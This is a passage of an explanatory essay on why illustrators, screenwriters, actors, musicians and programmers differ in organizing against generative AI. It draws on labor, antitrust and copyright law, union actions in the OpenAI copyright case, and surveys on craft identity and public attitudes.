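The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 would not protect the 200 cover illustrators. It gives employees the right to organize and strike, forbids employers to fire them for doing so, and requires an employer to negotiate with a union chosen by a majority of its workers. Congress excluded independent contractors in 1947. To decide who is a contractor, the National Labor Relations Board considers who controls the work, who supplies the tools, how the worker is paid, and whether the worker is really running a business. Cover illustrators usually work at home with their own equipment, for several publishers that pay by the picture. The publishers could therefore ignore the illustrators and stop hiring anyone who had joined the group.

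A worker hired for a short job can still be an employee. A voice actor may spend a single afternoon with a game studio, but the studio sets the time and place and directs the performance. Under a SAG-AFTRA contract, the actor is an employee for that afternoon. Screenwriters won employee status in 1938, when the labor board rejected the studios' argument that writers were independent artists. Playwrights, who license their plays to producers, generally count as contractors. Their association, the Dramatists Guild, can recommend contract terms but, unlike the Writers Guild, cannot call a strike.

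Antitrust law adds a further risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 treats the 200 illustrators as competing businesses. If they agree on a minimum price, they are fixing prices, which is illegal however modest the price, and so is jointly refusing work until clients pay it. Price-fixing can be a crime, although a prosecution of freelancers on this scale would be unusual. A client that overpaid can also sue for three times its loss. Unions are free of this risk because Congress exempted organized labor from antitrust law in 1914 and strengthened the exemption in 1932, but courts have generally applied the exemption only to employees.

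A good cause has not protected contractors from antitrust law at the Supreme Court. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients for an hourly fee from the city, refused new cases until the fee rose. The city gave in, but the court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had fixed prices. Musicians have also faced antitrust action. In 2017 the American Guild of Organists settled a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint about, among other things, its pay schedules for organists.

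Antitrust law has some exceptions for independent contractors. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the American Federation of Musicians set minimum prices for bandleaders, many of them contractors, because leaders who undercut one another would have driven down the wages of the players they hired. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike for higher fees even if they were contractors, since they were selling only their labor. In January 2025 the FTC took a similar view of contractors who organize over pay and working conditions. But the 2022 ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states, and the FTC's position does not stop a client from suing.

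Illustrators can still lobby, sue and protest in public, which is mostly what they have done. Asking ArtStation to turn on the NoAI tag by default did not involve agreeing on a price. The law therefore helps explain why illustrators have won rules on AI training but no fees. A class action is one of the few legally safe ways for freelancers to get a common payment, because a court has to approve the settlement.

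### Exemptions in Europe and proposals in Congress

The European Union has moved further than the United States. In 2014 its highest court ruled on a Dutch agreement that set minimum fees for self-employed musicians who stood in for absent orchestra members. The court held that competition law did not forbid the agreement if the substitutes were self-employed in name only.

European Commission guidelines issued in September 2022 allow people who work alone and sell mainly their own labor to bargain collectively if they earn at least half of their work income from one client, work side by side with a client's employees, or get their work through a digital labor platform. The commission also promised not to act against collective agreements with a client that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

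Few of the 200 cover illustrators would earn half their income from one publisher. In Europe they could still bargain with a large publisher under the commission's promise, though not with a novelist who needed one cover. They would first have to form an organization, and the guidelines do not oblige any publisher to negotiate. Netflix is far above the size threshold, but the German dubbing actors who boycotted it in 2026 had no new clause by early February. Their experience suggests that permission to bargain is of limited use to workers who cannot make the other side agree.

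Proposals in Congress have been narrower. A 2004 Senate bill would have let playwrights negotiate jointly with producers. The Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Ted Deutch introduced in 2021, would have let independent musicians negotiate jointly with large streaming services. Representative Deborah Ross introduced a new version in 2023 that also covered negotiations with AI developers. Congress passed none of these bills.

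A different approach is to count more freelancers as employees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would do this among other things. The institute wrote it as part of a series with union allies, including a body of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Under the bill, a worker would be a contractor only if the work fell outside the client's usual business and the worker met two other conditions. Drawing covers for a publisher might well fall within its usual business.

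Many freelancers would not welcome the change. When California adopted a similar test for its employment laws in 2019, writers, musicians and other freelancers complained that clients would stop hiring them. The legislature exempted many of them, including illustrators, the following year. This opposition suggests that the legal ban is not the only reason creative freelancers lack unions, since some prefer to stay independent even though they give up the right to strike.

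### One bargaining table or a thousand clients

Suppose the law did allow the 200 illustrators to strike, and each had five clients that none of the others worked for. After a month, 1,000 clients would each be missing a picture or two. Most could use a stock photograph, a generated image or an illustrator who wasn't on strike. The illustrators would have lost a month's income, but no client would have lost enough to give in. A publisher that did agree to pay $500 more per cover would also be at a disadvantage against competitors still paying the old price.

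The screenwriters avoided both problems in 2023 because the studios bargained together. The legal exemption for deals negotiated with a union also protects the studios, which could face antitrust claims for holding down pay if they agreed on writers' minimum fees without one.

*Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of industry-wide bargaining as rare in the United States and reports a "great mismatch" between exposure to AI and union strength. Finance is highly exposed, but unions represent only about 1 percent of its workers. Education is the exception among the more exposed industries, with moderate exposure and high union coverage. The mismatch helps explain why other occupations have not copied the writers' contract.

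Labor law explains less about programmers. Most are employees with a full legal right to organize and strike, and many work for a few very large companies. But American law does not require companies to bargain together. If Google's employees won a limit on AI monitoring, Meta would not have to follow it, so Google would have a stronger reason to resist than a studio whose competitors had accepted the same terms. This makes bargaining harder, but it was not a reason to avoid forming a union in 2023, when programmers could have organized and mostly did not.

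### Does fear of automation create demand for unions?

A union may lead its members to mobilize against AI, or the threat of AI may lead workers to want a union. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested the second possibility on 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

Researchers first asked each person how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. They then told a random half of the sample the average estimate that workers in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. An average of 40 percent was bad news for someone who had answered 10 percent and good news for someone who had answered 60 percent. Because the half was chosen at random, any later difference between otherwise similar workers who did and did not see the figure should come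 from the news.

Mildly bad news raised people's stated likelihood of joining a union, or staying in one, by 2.8 percentage points. Very bad news, at least 50 points worse than the person's own estimate, raised it by 9.3 points. Good news made no difference. The bad news did not increase plans to retrain or change occupation, so in Hirschman's terms it pushed people toward voice but not exit.

Golin and Rauh's result is suggestive but not strong. Relatively few people were 50 points too optimistic, and joining a union was one of about twenty outcomes they measured, so chance could explain part of the effect. They also recorded only what people intended to do.

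Intentions can be a poor guide to action. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of real online petitions about AI and automation (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). About 43 percent said they would sign one, but about 3 percent did. If people acted on their union intentions at the same rate, the 9.3-point effect would fall to less than one point. Joining a union differs from signing a petition, but it usually takes more commitment.

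Battiston and colleagues also showed some participants a fictional political statement about the technology. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, while an optimistic or balanced one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling* from 2026, more than 90 percent of working people favored job and privacy protections from AI. The federation has an interest in that result, but even a neutral poll with the same result would not show who was ready to act.

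Golin and Rauh's data also give reason to doubt that programmers stayed unorganized because they weren't afraid of automation. In early 2022, workers in information and communication were already more afraid of it than those in any other industry. Among people under 40 in the top tenth of earners, the average estimate of the risk was nearly 50 percent. If fear were enough to produce unions, technology companies should have seen organizing drives well before 2026.

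### What besides fear makes workers organize

According to the labor market explanation, workers who can easily find another job have little reason to organize. Experiments give this only weak support. In *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity*, Pezold, Jäger and Nüß (2023) note that a strong job market could also help unions, because workers would have less to fear from being fired. When they led American workers to believe that jobs were easier to find, stated support for unions rose slightly, but a measure of actual behavior did not change. However, the study covered workers in general, few of whom had the pay, shares and job offers that programmers had in 2021.

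Differences in bargaining power within an occupation may matter more. *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?* (Biasi, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from an experiment with union organizers, a change in teachers' pay in Wisconsin, and an experiment during the 2023 writers' strike. In all three, unequal pay weakened support for the union, and workers who could get a good deal on their own were the most likely to withdraw their support. This fits programmers, since a sought-after engineer can negotiate a large stock package alone. It may also become a problem for the Writers Guild, whose best-paid members already earn far more than the union minimums.

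Union victories elsewhere can also encourage workers to organize. *Winning is Contagious* (2026), a study of American union elections from 1961 to 2025, finds that a narrow union win led to further wins in the same industry and state. In a separate experiment with 9,000 low-wage workers, news of recent union victories raised support for unions and made people think their coworkers supported them too. News about the strength of the job market had little effect. Programmers are not low-wage workers, but something similar may have happened in 2026, when petitions and union drives at different employers followed one another within weeks.

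In *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, Axios reported in July 2026 that AI protections were spreading fastest in industries with long union histories and repeated threats to workers' livelihoods. Those two conditions usually occur together, so counting contracts cannot separate their effects. Dates help a little. The writers', actors' and musicians' unions are many decades old, so fear of generative AI cannot have created them. At the University of California, fear of layoffs and understaffing came first, and 2,100 technology workers then joined an existing union in 2026.

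### Unions that do not fight AI

Some unions accept automation. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker, 2022) contrasts Rotterdam's dockworkers, who have struck to slow it, with Las Vegas resort workers, who have been more accommodating, and attributes such differences largely to the mix of occupations within a union. The mix probably matters because a machine that threatens a union's cooks may not harm its housekeepers or bartenders. The Writers Guild's film and television contract covers people who nearly all do the same job, so a threat to that job threatens almost everyone who votes on the contract.

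Other union members gain from AI. Unions represent 17.4 percent of American construction and extraction workers, a higher share than in film and sound recording. Building trades unions have supported new data centers because the projects employ their members. These workers have no grievance to mobilize over, so their case is consistent with the idea that unions help workers mobilize, but it shows that high union coverage alone cannot predict protest.

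Union coverage also cannot explain why mobilization changes over time within one occupation. The Writers Guild struck in 2023 but settled in three weeks in 2026, with the same members, legal rights and bargaining partner. Among computer workers, coverage fell slightly, from 4.7 percent in 2024 to 4.4 percent in 2025, just before the petitions and union drives began.

The illustrators who protested on ArtStation in December 2022 had no union to organize the protest, yet they acted months before the unionized writers. Not having a contract may have helped them act early. The Writers Guild's agreement, like most American union contracts, bars strikes while it is in force, so writers could not have struck over ChatGPT before May 2023. Illustrators can protest at any time, but no company has to negotiate with them.

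## Who owns the work, and who can license it

No company has to bargain with freelance illustrators over AI, but copyright law may require it to ask their permission, because the owner of a work controls who may copy it. According to the third explanation, people object to AI training when it is already customary in their field to ask permission and pay before using someone's work. The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection* describes a 2025 letter to the White House in which actors, writers, directors and musicians appealed to that custom. They argued that AI companies should negotiate licenses with copyright holders, as every other industry does. Many of the signatories do not own the copyright in the films, shows or recordings that made them famous.

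Licensing a work is different from occupational licensing, the state permit that nurses and electricians need to practice. None of the five occupations requires such a permit.

### Who can say no

A studio usually owns the screenplays it commissions, because American law treats them as "works made for hire" and the studio as their author. Writers of original material keep what are called separated rights, and the Writers Guild relied on these in a December 2024 letter to the studios, shortly after The Atlantic reported that a data set used to train AI contained subtitles from thousands of films and episodes. In the letter, which TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* prints in full, the guild argued that studios hold these writers' remaining rights "in trust," that these include the right to train AI, and that the studios therefore have a duty to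 protect that right. The argument would not help writers hired to adapt a novel or rewrite someone else's script. Disney and Universal did sue Midjourney in June 2025, but over pictures of their characters.

Copyright helps voice actors even less, because it covers a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. They rely on the right of publicity, which comes from state law. When Bette Midler's agent turned down a Ford commercial in the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled for Midler in 1988, but only because her voice was distinctive and widely known, a test few game actors could meet.

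Newer laws give ordinary performers more protection. California adopted two laws on performers' replicas in 2024, according to CBS News. One voids some vague replica clauses in contracts that performers signed without a lawyer or a union, and the other requires an estate's consent for a replica of a dead performer. Tennessee added voices to its publicity law the same year. In New York, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the company Lovo, accusing it of selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge rejected their claim that the clones infringed copyright but let them pursue claims under state law.

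Crabtree-Ireland, the SAG-AFTRA negotiator, told senators that for his union, AI regulation starts with members' voices and likenesses. But publicity rights deal with imitation, so a model that learns how English sounds from 10,000 actors and speaks in a voice unlike any of theirs probably violates nobody's rights of this kind. German law goes further by giving performers rights in recordings of their work, which may be why Netflix wrote AI training into its German dubbing contracts.

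Freelance illustrators usually keep their copyrights and license each picture for a stated use, such as the cover of one edition. On paper this is the strongest position of the five occupations, but enforcing those rights is expensive. American law requires owners to register a work before suing over it, and those who registered too late can claim only their actual losses and the infringer's profits, which may be almost nothing for one picture among billions. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* cites research finding that online platforms have long enforced copyright firmly for powerful corporations, to the detriment of independent artists.

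Musicians are used to being paid for uses of their work that they did not approve. Since 1909 American law has let anyone record a cover of a published song for a set fee, without the songwriter's permission. Internet radio stations can play recordings on similar terms, and the law gives 50 percent of their payments to the label, 45 percent to the featured artist, and 5 percent to session musicians and backing singers. A session guitarist who owns no rights in a recording therefore has a legal precedent for expecting a share.

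Programmers who publish code under an open-source license have already given permission to anyone who meets its conditions, and lawyers disagree about whether AI training triggers those conditions. Code that programmers write at work belongs to their employer. One software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that if an AI model is trained on such code, even the credit should go to the company.

Custom can also differ within an occupation. Two creative writers in the same study disagreed about work they had sold. One, who freelanced for clients, felt that the work belonged to the client once the client had paid, and did not much mind if it was used to train an AI. The other, who also wrote for publishers, thought it unfair for a publisher to keep profiting without giving the writer a share. Two interviews are weak evidence, but each view matches the terms on which writers usually sell such work.

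### A hundred thousand works of each kind

Suppose courts reject fair use and an AI developer wants lawful access to 100,000 works of each kind in the table. It offers $10 a work, or $1 million for each kind.

| 100,000 of these | Whom the developer must ask | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplays | Mostly studios | Studios; writers have no guaranteed share |
| Voice recordings | Each recording's owner, and each actor whose voice the model will imitate | The owner; actors only for imitation |
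| Illustrations | Illustrators, one by one | Illustrators |
| Recorded songs | The label, and every publisher with a share of the song | Labels and publishers, which pay artists and songwriters under their contracts |
| Open-source projects | Nobody, if the developer meets the license conditions | Nobody |
| Companies' private code | Each company | The company; programmers have their salaries |

Illustrations would take the most work to license. If each illustrator had 20 suitable pictures, the developer would need 5,000 agreements. At two hours per agreement, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person. Each illustrator would receive $200.

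A few dozen contracts might cover most of the screenplays, but the whole $1 million would go to studios. Under its 2026 contract, the guild could ask for a meeting about payment. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* cites people familiar with the contract talks, who said the studios did not want to set any compensation for such deals during this contract. The guild would not have a right even to that meeting over a private model made for a studio's own use. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers union demands studios stop tech companies from using AI to train* (2024) reported that Runway agreed that year to make such a model for Lionsgate, for tasks such as storyboarding.

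A developer in a hurry will therefore go to whoever controls a large catalog, and many of the people who made the works will learn about the deal afterward.

Real training sets are far larger. At 20 pictures per person, two billion images would require 100 million agreements. The law professor Matthew Sag, who supported neither side in the OpenAI copyright case, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, counters in its own brief that robust markets for training licenses already exist. Book publishers likewise told the court that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable" (quoted in Albanese 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*).

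Both sides have a point, because they have different owners in mind. A record label can license a million recordings in one contract, but most American illustrators belong to no society that could do the same for them. Nordic countries partly solve this problem by letting a society that represents many owners also license nonmembers' works, unless the nonmembers opt out. Illustrators who protested against ArtStation's opt-out tag might also object to having to opt out of these licenses.

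### Why the unions joined a copyright case

On October 30, 2026, SAG-AFTRA, the AFM and both Writers Guilds filed a joint amicus brief, which gives a court the views of outsiders to a case, asking a federal judge in Manhattan to reject fair use as a defense for AI training. The case combines a dozen or more suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild. The parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on books and news articles is fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft say it is, because their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying for products that compete with their own.

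The federal government had already sided with OpenAI on training. In its September filing, the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use could thwart creative and scientific progress. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from what a model produces for the public. Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). By late November the written arguments were complete, but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

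The unions said they were defending the livelihoods of more than 250,000 workers (Fischer, 2026, *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*). Few of those workers own the copyright in what they make, but many depend on the owner being able to charge for it. If training is fair use, AI developers don't need to buy licenses from studios, and the studios will have no licensing income for the Writers Guild to ask about. The musicians' claim to a share of their labels' AI income would be worth little if AI companies stopped paying the labels. A year earlier, SAG-AFTRA's leaders had made a similar argument about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, telling members that honoring copyright only when owners opted out "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry," TheWrap reported.

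Because of this shared interest, the Recording Industry Association of America, the major labels' trade body, also filed a brief supporting the Times, even while the AFM was suing Universal and Warner over the money from AI licenses. The labels must win the right to charge for AI use before the union can win a share of the fees.

The unions also argued that workers suffer whether or not they own anything. *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their statement that unlicensed training harms "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as the news companies. According to Kang, they also quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre fiction authors would worry more about AI replacing them on Amazon as the models improved.

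This second argument is legally weaker. Judges deciding fair use consider how the copying affects the market for the original work. The plaintiffs' theory of "market dilution" is that large amounts of AI output can damage that market even if none of it copies a particular book. Authors Alliance, a group of authors that supports OpenAI on fair use, called this "ordinary competition." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the copyright in *Bridgerton* can't be used to keep other romance novels off the market. The plaintiffs also lost evidence for dilution in October, when Stein excluded a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. Albanese reports that OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a funding conflict, which the author denies.

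If a court rejected the dilution argument, the unions' members would still have a real complaint about jobs, but copyright law would not recognize it. The ruling would not necessarily defeat their argument about licensing income, which depends on whether the judge thinks developers should have to buy licenses at all.

The Writers Guild of America East also represents journalists, and the staff of The Intercept, one of the news organizations suing OpenAI, unionized with it in 2017.

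Unions can file a brief without any action from individual members, so a brief is better evidence of the unions' strategy than of members' anger. It does show that people can have a stake in copyright without owning copyrights themselves.

### Deals that calm people and deals that provoke them

Licensing can feed protest by giving people a claim, or calm it by offering them money. Three kinds of deal give a rough test.

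Stock-image agencies sell pictures on behalf of photographers and illustrators, called contributors. In October 2022 Shutterstock, which had supplied pictures for training OpenAI's image generator, announced a fund to pay contributors whose work went into training data. Adobe trained its own image generator, Firefly, largely on its stock library, and in 2023 began paying contributors a bonus based partly on how many pictures they had supplied and how well those had sold. Both companies relied on terms that contributors had already accepted. Some contributors complained that Adobe had used their pictures to build a competitor without asking them, but nothing on the scale of the ArtStation protest followed.

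Musicians became more active after their labels made deals. Within a year of the first settlements with Suno and Udio, 31 organizations had published their open letter, and the AFM had sued and started its public campaign. Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI set off the protest there, although contributors had never expected payment.

The funds paid the people who made the pictures, however little, while the other two deals paid a company between the makers and the AI developer. This suggests that people are more likely to object to a license when someone else keeps the money. But stock contributors had also always let an agency sell their pictures to strangers, so we would expect a mild reaction from them anyway. They also had no union, whereas session musicians had a union and a contract clause to sue over.

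An occupation's licensing customs predict what its members ask for better than whether they protest. Session players want a share of the fees, and open-source programmers want their names kept on their code. But some of the people who protested in 2024 and 2026 had no such customs. Movement performers in video games generally own no copyright in their recorded movements, and Meta's employees had no tradition of licensing their mouse clicks.

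## Craft identity, peer pressure and public sympathy

Some people object to AI in work that they neither own nor sell. Craft identity, their attachment to doing the work with their own skill, might explain why. For example, a cellist who would still practice every day after winning the lottery has a strong craft identity.

Researchers rarely measure people's attachment to their work directly. They ask people which parts of a job they would hand to AI, how absorbed they feel working with and without it, or what they think of it. Opinions of AI are the weakest of these measures, because people may dislike it for reasons unrelated to love of the work.

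### Three objections to an image generator

Artists who refuse AI often give several reasons at once. Some say generating a picture removes the part of the work they love. Some object that developers trained the models without asking anyone, and some worry about what colleagues would think.

If a company released an image generator trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid, an illustrator with a purely moral objection to training could start using it. An illustrator who would miss drawing would still refuse. One who mainly feared colleagues' judgment might use any generator, however it was trained, as long as nobody could tell.

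These objections also lead to different actions. Campaigners can demand consent to training through a contract or a lawsuit. People cannot sue over losing the pleasure of drawing, although screenwriters did win a rule that studios cannot make them write with AI. Fear of colleagues' judgment gives people nothing to demand, but it can discourage members of an organized group from going against it.

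Adobe's *Future of Creative Work* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 creative workers in the United States, Britain and Japan, suggests that the moral objection is more than fear for one's job. Among the professions surveyed, illustrators and artists were the most concerned about training without consent (48.2 percent). Video professionals were the least concerned about it (32.3 percent), even though they worried most about AI as a threat to their profession.

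### Where creative workers resist most

Tsao and colleagues graded how far different creative fields had taken up AI, using 57 papers published between 2022 and early 2025.

| Field | Highest adoption | Strongest resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual art and design | Digital art, graphic design, concept art | Traditional fine art, specialized craft |
| Writing | Content marketing, editorial support | Literary fiction, personal essays, traditional poetry |
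| Performing arts | Electronic music, experimental dance, audio engineering | Classical music, traditional dance, dramatic theater |

Resistance was strongest where people prize bodily skill, cultural authenticity or an idea of "pure" creativity. The reviewers classify each field by how far its practitioners can turn their skill into explicit rules and by whether they produce a physical object or a digital file.

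This is consistent with people refusing AI because it would make their work less meaningful, but it does not match which occupations have protested. Many of ArtStation's users work on games and films, where concept art is a common job, and the review puts concept artists among the heaviest users of AI. It also says screenwriters often take a "functional stance" and use AI to streamline tasks, yet screenwriters went on strike. Sculptors have little reason to protest against software that cannot carve, while people who deliver digital files may have more to lose from AI even if they feel less horror at it.

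The grades are coarse, and Tsao and colleagues did not weight the papers by quality. Their finding on age is also in doubt. They report that beginners were enthusiastic while senior practitioners feared for the value of their expertise, as one would expect if people identify more with their craft the longer they practice it. But Adobe found that the youngest American creative professionals were the least excited about AI, with 39 percent of those aged 18 to 24 excited, compared with 54 percent of those aged 25 to 34. The shrinking job market for young workers may have changed their minds after most of the reviewed papers came out.

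Opinions also differ by trade. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports on a survey of 500 British creative professionals by DIGIT Lab, a research center at the University of Exeter. In the survey, 81 percent of designers thought AI dulled creativity, compared with 63 percent of writers and journalists. Only 52 percent of designers used AI, compared with 94 percent of the whole sample. If both usage figures are right, designers made up at most an eighth of the sample, or about 60 people, so the ranking of trades is shaky. Even if the ranking holds, designers as a trade have not organized anything comparable to the screenwriters' strike.

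A survey's sponsor and wording both affect its results. DIGIT Lab asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised," which encourages agreement, and 78 percent agreed. Adobe, which sells AI tools, classed only 10 percent of its respondents as skeptics. Some of the gap between the two surveys may be real, since a person can find AI useful for brainstorming and still find its pictures bland.

### Artists with little income to lose

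*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* helps separate the role of craft from that of income, because only one of the 15 queer artists in the study lived mainly from art. When researchers interviewed them in the spring of 2024, eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did.

Many of them made art as gifts or to find a community, and five, when discussing AI, talked about whether art has a "soul." One fan fiction writer felt guilty for once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values." The guilt came from how developers had trained the model and from its effect on other people's jobs; the chatbot had not replaced any of the writer's own craft or income.

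Consent would have resolved only part of the objection. One participant said it would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use the models to make images that demean others. Some of the artists liked the strange, glitchy pictures of early image generators and lost interest as the output became more realistic, so they were not against machines in art as such.

These artists cared about money, but mostly about what other people earned or lost. An illustrator's main concern was that people were using AI at the expense of working artists, writers and actors. Two others had few qualms about private use but objected when somebody profited from it. A musician thought the fear of being replaced would disappear if nobody had to make a living from art. The study weakens the claim that artists oppose AI only to protect their own earnings, but it does not show that love of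 craft alone is enough to make them oppose it.

They mostly responded with refusal, such as avoiding the tools or, in one case, showing art only in person. A few described people calling out suspected AI art on social media, which is closer to collective enforcement.

### Hiding AI from colleagues

Anthropic (2025) used its chatbot Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of the 125 who worked in creative fields, nearly half were writers and a fifth were visual artists. Among these creatives, 97 percent said AI saved them time and 68 percent said it improved their work, but 70 percent mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgment of their AI use. One map artist did not want their business image tied to the stigma around AI.

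The figure for creatives is less distinctive when compared with the general workforce, where 69 percent mentioned social stigma. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague professed to hate AI, and told nobody about using it. Fear of judgment therefore cannot explain by itself why illustrators organized and office workers did not. The penalties differ more than the fear does, since an illustrator risks being blacklisted and an office worker risks an awkward conversation.

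Anthropic sells the product that conducted the interviews, and it recruited participants through crowdworker platforms, where people who avoid AI are probably rare. Nearly all of the creatives said AI saved them time, so the sample can't have included many who refuse to use it. The interviews do show that some creatives use AI and hide it, so an occupation can look more united against AI than it is.

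An experiment supports the idea that people avoid AI partly to protect their image. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension that depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the task worse. Sorting images involves little craft to defend, so concern about how they looked to others was enough to reduce AI use.

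### Do programmers care less about craft?

Most programmers who answered Stack Overflow's surveys viewed AI favorably, but studies suggest that developers are still attached to writing code. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 481 programmers, who most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to hand that activity to AI. They were happier to delegate tests and explanatory text. Adobe did not find this pattern among creatives, who used AI as much or more for the tasks they rated as most creative. The surveys asked different questions, but they don't support the idea that programmers guard their craft less than designers or photographers do.

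Mali and colleagues also ran a survey in which 48 people, mostly software engineers, rated 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus and less control over the code and its design. The differences were larger among people with at least five years of experience, who had learned to program before these tools existed. The sample was small, and respondents relied partly on memory. In a repeated survey that Mali and colleagues cite, the share of engineers who thought AI had worsened their focus, mental load or feedback rose from 14 to 27 percent over six months, although 84 percent reported higher productivity both times.

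*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, 2026) is more positive, finding that professional developers were generally satisfied, particularly when AI did monotonous, repetitive tasks. Few people build an identity on those tasks, so developers could welcome this help and still feel a loss in other parts of their work. In *Coding With AI* (2025), a study of practitioners' accounts, experienced developers worried about losing the enjoyment of solving problems by hand. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) concludes that the craft "has changed shape" as developers move from writing code to supervising AI.

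Programmers seem to be divided over what their craft is. Orchard (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, distinguishes "craft-lovers," who enjoy writing code, from "make-it-go people," who want to see the program work. Before AI, both groups wrote code by hand, so nobody could tell them apart. Hong (2026), in *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft*, agrees that AI tools revealed this division rather than created it. An occupation split this way will struggle to agree on a demand, because some programmers mourn the work that others were glad to hand over.

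Even the craft-lovers do not necessarily protest. The programmer Nolan Lawson, whom Orchard quotes, compared writing code to molding clay and mourned its loss, but also wrote, "I don't celebrate the new world, but I also don't resist it." Orchard's grief was mostly about the open web and a changing job market, which Orchard considers easier to do something about. Programmers who lost the pleasure of coding to tools they had chosen had no one to make demands of until employers made AI compulsory.

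Using the tools may also weaken workers' objections to them. Jia, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Will potential threats persist?*, interviewed 18 creative workers, including programmers, recruited partly through Chinese social media. They concluded that workers tend to start out hostile to AI and become less worried as they use it. One programmer had resisted at first, but this "proved ineffective." Another participant had already quit programming, believing AI would take the job. The interviews all took place in April 2024, so the evidence that attitudes changed depends partly on what participants remembered.

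If hostility does soften with use, peer pressure helps preserve it, because illustrators who fear a blacklist never try the tools long enough to change their minds. In many software offices, managers instead reward AI use in performance reviews. The closest equivalent in software to the illustrators' norm is open-source projects that ban AI-written code.

### Which jobs Americans want to keep human

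Public sympathy could help an occupation mobilize by making employers fear their customers' reaction. In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations to learn which jobs Americans think it wrong to automate. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the method. Each person rated 10 occupations, so about 25 people rated each one. They answered seven items, including whether they would feel betrayed to find AI used in the job, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if its score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than sampling error could explain.

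About 12 percent of occupations met that test, and 42 percent were ambivalent. Each occupation received only 25 ratings, so some may have been classed as ambivalent only because their averages were imprecise. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and search marketing strategists 2.31.

Most other resistance depended on how well AI performed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that people supported automating 30 percent of occupations with current AI, and would support automating 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than human workers. Occupations that rely on the public's low opinion of AI's work may therefore lose support as models improve.

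HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) places artists in the protected group, along with athletes and funeral directors. The illustrators' protests therefore fit the idea that sympathy and mobilization go together. Clergy, childcare workers and funeral directors do not fit it, since they have strong moral protection but have staged no comparable protests, probably because AI can do little of their work. Harvard's summaries give no scores for screenwriters, actors, musicians or programmers, so it is unclear whether those four occupations fit.

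The survey also came after the Hollywood strikes and nearly three years after the ArtStation protest. Some Americans may have thought it wrong to automate artists' jobs because artists had spent those years saying so. Respondents judged other people's occupations, and about 94 percent favored AI that assists workers. They would probably not object if a publisher gave its staff illustrators an image generator, but most of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey would.

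Sympathy influences some people who might otherwise replace artists with AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of American workers about AI in their own jobs, quotes one who used AI for research but would never use it to replace artists. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their use of AI, including a marketing worker who would extend an existing promotional image with AI but not generate a whole show poster, because that would take away the "integrity of art itself."

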